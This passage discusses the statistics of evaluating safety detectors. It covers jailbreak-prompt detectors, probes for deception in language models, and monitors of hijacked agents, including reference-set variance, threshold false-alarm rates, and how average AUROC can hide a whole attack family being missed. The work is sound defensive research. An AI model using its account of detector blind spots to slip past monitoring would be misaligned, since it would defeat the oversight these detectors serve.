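The formula and a bootstrap of the test items both treat the detector's scores as fixed. Every bootstrap replicate uses the same 100 references, so the interval describes one fitted detector. It doesn't show how the result would change if another team picked its own 100 prompts, perhaps with no computer code among them.

If the two kinds of chance are independent, their variances add. Suppose the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.03 across reference draws. The total standard deviation is then √(0.023² + 0.03²) = 0.038, and the 95% range widens from ±0.044 to ±0.074. Testing on 10,000 inputs of each class would reduce the standard deviation from the test sample to about 0.002, but the total would still be 0.030.

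Which error matters depends on the decision. A hospital that buys a detector with its references included needs to account only for the error from the test sample, because its references are fixed. A team that will collect its own 100 prompts also needs to account for the error from the choice of references.

Many results come from a single draw of training data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on a language model's internal vectors to detect behaviours such as deception. They reported AUROCs with bootstrap intervals, using one fixed split of the data. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but the intervals can't include the effect of training on different examples. One of their deception test sets had only 54 examples, so they added a second with 742. With 27 examples in each class, an AUROC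 of 0.90 on the smaller set has a standard error of about 0.044 from test sampling alone.

### Redrawing references and test items together

The following procedure measures both kinds of error.

1. Set the test prompts aside and put the remaining safe prompts in a pool. Draw 100 at random, fit the detector, and repeat 50 times. Two draws from a pool of 40,000 share 0.25 prompts on average. Two draws from a pool of 500 share 20, which makes the results look more stable than they are.
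2. Score the same test prompts with every fitted version of both detectors. Keep any other random settings fixed, or vary them separately.
3. In each of 2,000 bootstrap replicates, pick one fitted version of each detector and resample the test prompts. Use the same resampled prompts for both detectors, and record the difference in AUROC on each benchmark. If the test set contains many variants of one request, resample whole groups of variants.
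4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

This range describes what a team could see with one draw and one test set. The average over 50 draws is more precise, because a standard deviation of 0.03 between draws adds only 0.004 to its standard error. A researcher can use that smaller figure to compare the methods' average performance, but for a team with one set of 100 prompts, the standard deviation between draws is still 0.03.

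The whole pool of 40,000 prompts yields only one detector, but fitting it on random halves of the pool gives a reasonable estimate of how much it would vary. A team that has only 100 prompts has no good way to draw comparable new sets from them. Resampling 100 prompts with replacement leaves about 63 distinct ones, so each new detector would have fewer distinct references than the real one.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, used a similar procedure for detectors that inspect an AI agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has redirected it. When comparing two detectors, they resampled the same recordings for both. If a detector had been trained several times, each replicate used one of those training runs. On one benchmark, they resampled 117 groups of recordings that shared a task, instead of treating every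 recording as independent.

They also corrected for making many comparisons. If two detectors are equally good on 18 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the detectors were equally good. Holm's correction sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. If the two smallest are 0.001 and 0.004, only the 0.001 result counts as significant, because 0.05/17 is 0.0029. The correction remains valid when benchmarks share their safe test prompts, as most of T3's do.

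### Fifty runs of a jailbreak detector

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how reference data affect the detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. Most of their experiments used MTK, a published detector with 800 safe and 800 malicious reference prompts. They tested it on four chat models and 12 families of jailbreaks.

At each of several layers of the language model, MTK sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and finds the k nearest safe ones. If m_j malicious references are closer than the j-th nearest safe one, the layer's value is

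r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ m_j

r is the average position of those k safe references in the sorted list. With k = 3 and safe references in positions 1, 3 and 6, the values of m_j are 0, 1 and 3, so r = 3.33. An Isolation Forest then scores how unusual the sequence of r values is for a safe prompt. This algorithm looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

Tehabsim and colleagues ran the published code with 50 random seeds. Each seed determined the reference prompts, the sample of test attacks and the random splits in the forest. The overall AUROC changed fairly little. But at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the share of one family that MTK caught on the Mistral model ranged from 0 to 1. The range was still 0 to 1 when they fixed the test prompts and the forest and redrew only the references.

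Detection can change this much while AUROC stays steady if all the prompts in a family get nearly the same score. Suppose they all score higher than 94% of safe prompts. The family's AUROC is 0.94, and a threshold with 5% false alarms catches none of them. If a new reference set moves them above 96% of safe prompts, the family's AUROC rises to 0.96 and the threshold catches them all. This raises the average AUROC over 12 families by less than 0.002. The same family came close to this pattern on Llama-2, where MTK caught 11% of it with 5.4% false alarms and all of it with 7.6%.

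The published seeds gave unusually good results. By average AUROC, they ranked second among the 50 runs on Llama-2 and first on the other three models. On Mistral, MTK detected the whole family with the published seed, but the median over the 50 seeds was 30% of the family. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds.

To test whether particular references caused such changes, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious references, refitting the forest and resetting the threshold each time. In a control condition, the replacements were ordinary prompts from the same source. In the main condition, the replacements had the same form as the family in question but did not overlap with the test prompts. The table gives the share of attacks caught for that family and then for the other eleven, averaged over three reference sets.

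| Replacement | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 / 0.610 | 0.002 / 0.785 | 0.438 / 0.472 | 0.011 / 0.563 |
| Ordinary prompts | 0.000 / 0.555 | 0.002 / 0.789 | 0.357 / 0.417 | 0.009 / 0.559 |
| Prompts like the family | 0.706 / 0.564 | 1.000 / 0.727 | 0.324 / 0.095 | 1.000 / 0.492 |

The targeted replacements greatly increased detection of the targeted family on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, but the ordinary replacements used as a control did not. Detection of the other families fell by 0.06 to 0.07 on Llama-3 and Vicuna. It also fell slightly on Llama-2, but we can't attribute that loss to the targeted prompts, because ordinary replacements caused a slightly larger one. On Mistral, the targeted replacements did not improve detection of the targeted family, and detection of the other families collapsed.

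A few faulty references can also affect AUROC. Three badly formatted entries in the source of malicious prompts often ranked close to this family on Llama-2. The family's AUROC tended to be higher when a draw included more of them (rank correlation 0.83 over 50 draws). All three together make up only 0.2% of MTK's reference set, but one alone is 1% of a set of 100.

This evidence is limited for the opening case because MTK's reference set has 1,600 prompts and the study did not include a set of 100. The variation between reference sets was also not consistently larger than the uncertainty from sampling test prompts. The range from 0 to 1 is the most extreme result, but uneven detection was common. In 11 of 16 combinations of a detector and a language model, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable family at the 5% threshold, even though the AUROC for that family was 0.85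 or more.

### Setting a threshold from 100 safe scores

A team that wants 5% false alarms can score 100 held-out safe prompts and flag any prompt that scores above the 96th-lowest score. This threshold flags four of the 100, but the false-alarm rate on future traffic could be quite different.

The distribution of that rate doesn't depend on the detector. Replace each safe score with the share of all safe traffic that scores below it. If there are no ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the question is where the 96th lowest of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 will fall. The share of safe traffic above it follows a known distribution, Beta(5, 96). Its mean is 5/101, or 4.95%, and its standard deviation is

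√[5 × 96 / (101² × 102)] = 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. In general, flagging above the k-th lowest of n scores gives a rate distributed as Beta(n + 1 − k, k). The table uses the threshold with the highest expected rate that doesn't exceed 5%.

| Held-out safe scores | Flag above | Expected false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Highest | 4.8% | 4.5 points | 0.1% to 16.8% |
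| 50 | 49th lowest | 3.9% | 2.7 points | 0.5% to 10.6% |
| 100 | 96th lowest | 5.0% | 2.1 points | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 951st lowest | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,501st lowest | 5.0% | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

If a detector screens 100,000 safe prompts a day, a threshold set from 100 reference scores could cause between 1,600 and 9,900 false alarms a day. With 10,000 scores, the range is 4,600 to 5,400.

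With 100 reference scores, the lowest expected false-positive rate is 1/101, or about 1%, which comes from flagging only inputs that score above all 100. The only lower setting under this rule is to flag nothing. An expected rate of 0.1% requires 999 scores. A developer can aim for a lower rate by fitting a curve to the 100 scores and extrapolating, but 100 scores are too few to check whether the curve is accurate beyond the highest scores.

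If exceeding 5% would cause serious problems, the team should aim well below it. Flagging only prompts that score above the second-highest of the 100 reference scores gives an expected rate of 2.0% and a 96% chance of staying at or below 5%, but the detector also catches fewer harmful prompts.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) tested whether false-alarm rates follow the predicted Beta distribution, using photographs of house numbers. They split about 530,000 images into 53 sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for 10% false alarms, and measured the actual rate on all the other images. The 53 rates closely followed the Beta distribution.

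### Dividing a budget of 100

The prompts used to set the threshold need to be separate from the reference set. If the references themselves were used, a nearest-neighbour detector would give each one a distance of 0, so the threshold would be 0 and the detector would flag every new prompt that wasn't an exact copy of a reference.

A total of 100 safe prompts must therefore supply both the references and the prompts used to set the threshold. With 80 references and 20 threshold prompts, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 16.8%. An even split narrows the range to between 0.5% and 10.6% but leaves only 50 references. A compromise is to score each of the 100 prompts against the other 99 and set the threshold from all 100 scores. This is easy for a nearest-neighbour detector, but the scores are not independent because they share most of their references, so the ranges in the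 table hold only roughly. Extra safe prompts may then be more useful for setting the threshold than as references.

### When traffic differs from the threshold data

The Beta distribution also applies only if the held-out prompts are a random sample of the traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a case where they were not, setting thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 curated prompts from Dolly and applying those thresholds to real users' prompts. MTK's false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. They calculated that chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. Thresholds set on 200 real prompts gave lower false-alarm rates, so sample size was not the cause.

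Part of the problem was that MTK's safe references also included Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues had removed exact overlaps, but the remaining Dolly prompts still resembled the references and scored low, so the threshold was too low for other text. Unused prompts from the same collection as the references are therefore a poor choice for setting a threshold.

Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-alarm rate on Llama-2 back to 5.4%, but it also cut the average share of attacks caught across the 12 families from 97% to 57%. Much of the original detection rate had depended on flagging far more safe prompts than intended.

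A benchmark can hide this kind of trade-off by using a different threshold for each OOD dataset, as the usual calculation of FPR@95 does. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, argue for using one threshold for all the datasets, chosen without the test outliers. They applied the ODIN detector to a CIFAR-10 classifier with a threshold that flagged 5% of ID images. The detector missed 4% of the OOD images in one dataset, 11% in another and 51% in a third, a set of house numbers. Someone who saw only the AUROC on the house numbers, 0.899, would have little reason to expect the detector to miss half of them.

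### A cautious version of AUROC

Novello and colleagues also proposed a correction to AUROC. A finite set of ID test inputs can make the false-positive rate look too low, which makes the AUROC look too high. Their conformal AUROC, based on earlier statistical work by Bates and colleagues, raises the measured false-positive rate at every threshold. The increases are large enough that, with a chosen probability such as 99%, no threshold has a true rate above its corrected rate. The corrected AUROC is the area under the resulting curve.

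On OpenOOD benchmarks, the correction at 99% confidence usually lowered a detector's result by one or two points. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour distance went from 0.907 to 0.897 and the plain softmax score from 0.877 to 0.866. Because the correction affects most detectors by similar amounts, it mainly changes the order of detectors that were nearly tied. For example, on near-OOD data for a 200-class version of ImageNet, OpenMax led ODIN by 0.8040 to 0.8032 before the correction and trailed by 0.7882 to 0.7885 after it.

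The correction would be much larger with 100 safe test prompts than with 10,000. A simple version adds √[ln(1/δ) / 2n] to every false-positive rate, where n is the number of safe (in-distribution) test prompts and δ is the accepted risk of error. For δ = 0.01, it adds 0.015 with 10,000 prompts and 0.152 with 100. The AUROC falls by about the same amount, so an AUROC of 0.90 would become roughly 0.885 with 10,000 prompts and 0.75 with 100.

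The correction suits a developer who has to show a regulator that a detector's false-alarm rates are not understated. It is less useful for choosing between detectors, because it ignores the advantage of testing both on the same inputs. It also does not account for random variation in the choice of OOD test inputs or references.

### From a false-alarm rate to a number of false alarms

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, converted results for surveillance video into false alarms per hour. His nearest-neighbour detector uses video frames of normal activity as its reference set. He set the threshold to catch 90% of anomalous frames and assumed ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. When the reference and test frames came from the same dataset, the average AUROC was 0.704 and the detector typically raised about 26,400 false alarms an hour. When they came from different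 datasets, the AUROC was 0.499 and the detector typically raised about 32,500. Random scores would produce 32,400, because catching 90% of anomalous frames at random means flagging 90% of all frames.

These figures probably overstate what an operator would see. The calculation appears to treat every frame in the hour as normal, and it counts each flagged frame as a separate alarm, although a real system would merge consecutive ones. Rashidi also tested simple detectors with modest AUROCs. But even if the rate were a thousand times lower, one camera would still produce 26 false alarms an hour.

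The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common real problems are. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 1% are harmful, and its detector flags 80% of harmful prompts and 5% of safe ones. It raises 800 real alarms from the 1,000 harmful prompts and 4,950 false alarms from the 99,000 safe ones. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is 800 / 5,750, or 14%.

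A threshold set from 100 safe scores could plausibly give a false-alarm rate anywhere from 1.6% to 9.9%. If we assume for simplicity that detection stays at 80%, precision would be 34% at the lowest false-alarm rate and 8% at the highest. A reviewer who expected one alarm in seven to be real might find that the share is one in three or one in thirteen.

Benchmarks rarely show this, because harmful examples are far more common in them than in most real traffic. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. Precision also depended on the mix of safe sessions, falling from 11.7% when all of them were ordinary to 3.9% when all of them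 were harmless but designed to look suspicious.

### Rules to write down before the first run

A researcher who has already seen the results can usually find a benchmark, threshold or reference draw that favours one detector. Fixing the decision rules in advance makes this harder.

A team should first set the smallest difference that matters, based on the decision it has to make and not on the data. For example, it might decide that a gain of less than 0.02 in AUROC would not justify checking 39,900 more safe prompts. It can then compare this margin with the interval for the difference between the two detectors, including both sources of error.

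| 95% interval for A's AUROC minus B's | Conclusion with a margin of 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 0.025 to 0.060 | A is better by enough to matter |
| 0.004 to 0.016 | A is probably better, but not by enough to matter |
| −0.012 to 0.015 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| −0.010 to 0.045 | No winner; the data can't settle it |

If the detector will run at a fixed threshold, the margin should be a difference in the share of harmful prompts caught, because the jailbreak results show that AUROC can be a poor guide to that share.

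The team should also set a minimum for each domain, such as catching 70% of harmful prompts when the threshold allows 5% false alarms. Each domain needs enough harmful prompts in the test to check whether a detector meets that minimum. If a detector catches 80 of 100, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 72%, so it passes. If it catches 16 of 20, the rate is still 80%, but the lower limit is about 60%, so the result is undecided.

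A test that requires a detector to pass in every domain needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a lucky result in one domain can't make up for a failure in another. A claim that the detector beats a rival in at least one domain needs a correction such as Holm's. If the claim covers future traffic, the rules should also state the range of domain mixes, since Movahhedrad and colleagues showed that changing the mix can reverse a ranking.

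For a detector with 100 references, the minimum should apply to individual draws of references as well as to their average. A detector that catches every attack in a domain with three quarters of its draws and none with the rest would average 75% and pass a 70% minimum. A team could also require at least 45 of 50 draws to meet the minimum.

If neither detector meets the minimum, or the interval is still unresolved after the planned number of test prompts, the comparison has no winner. Adding prompts and rechecking until one detector leads makes a false winner more likely, unless the plan allowed for the extra checks. A team that still has to choose can decide on cost or speed, and should say that it did.

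A plan is less convincing if its authors had already seen some of the results. Abbasi and colleagues wrote plans for all their analyses, but they disclose that they completed one after they knew the results it covered, and they describe most of their findings as confirmatory re-runs. For one monitor, they registered a hash of the plan before running the monitor. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it lets others check that nobody has changed the plan since. They also found a reversal between two other detectors that their plan had not anticipated, and they labelled it exploratory.
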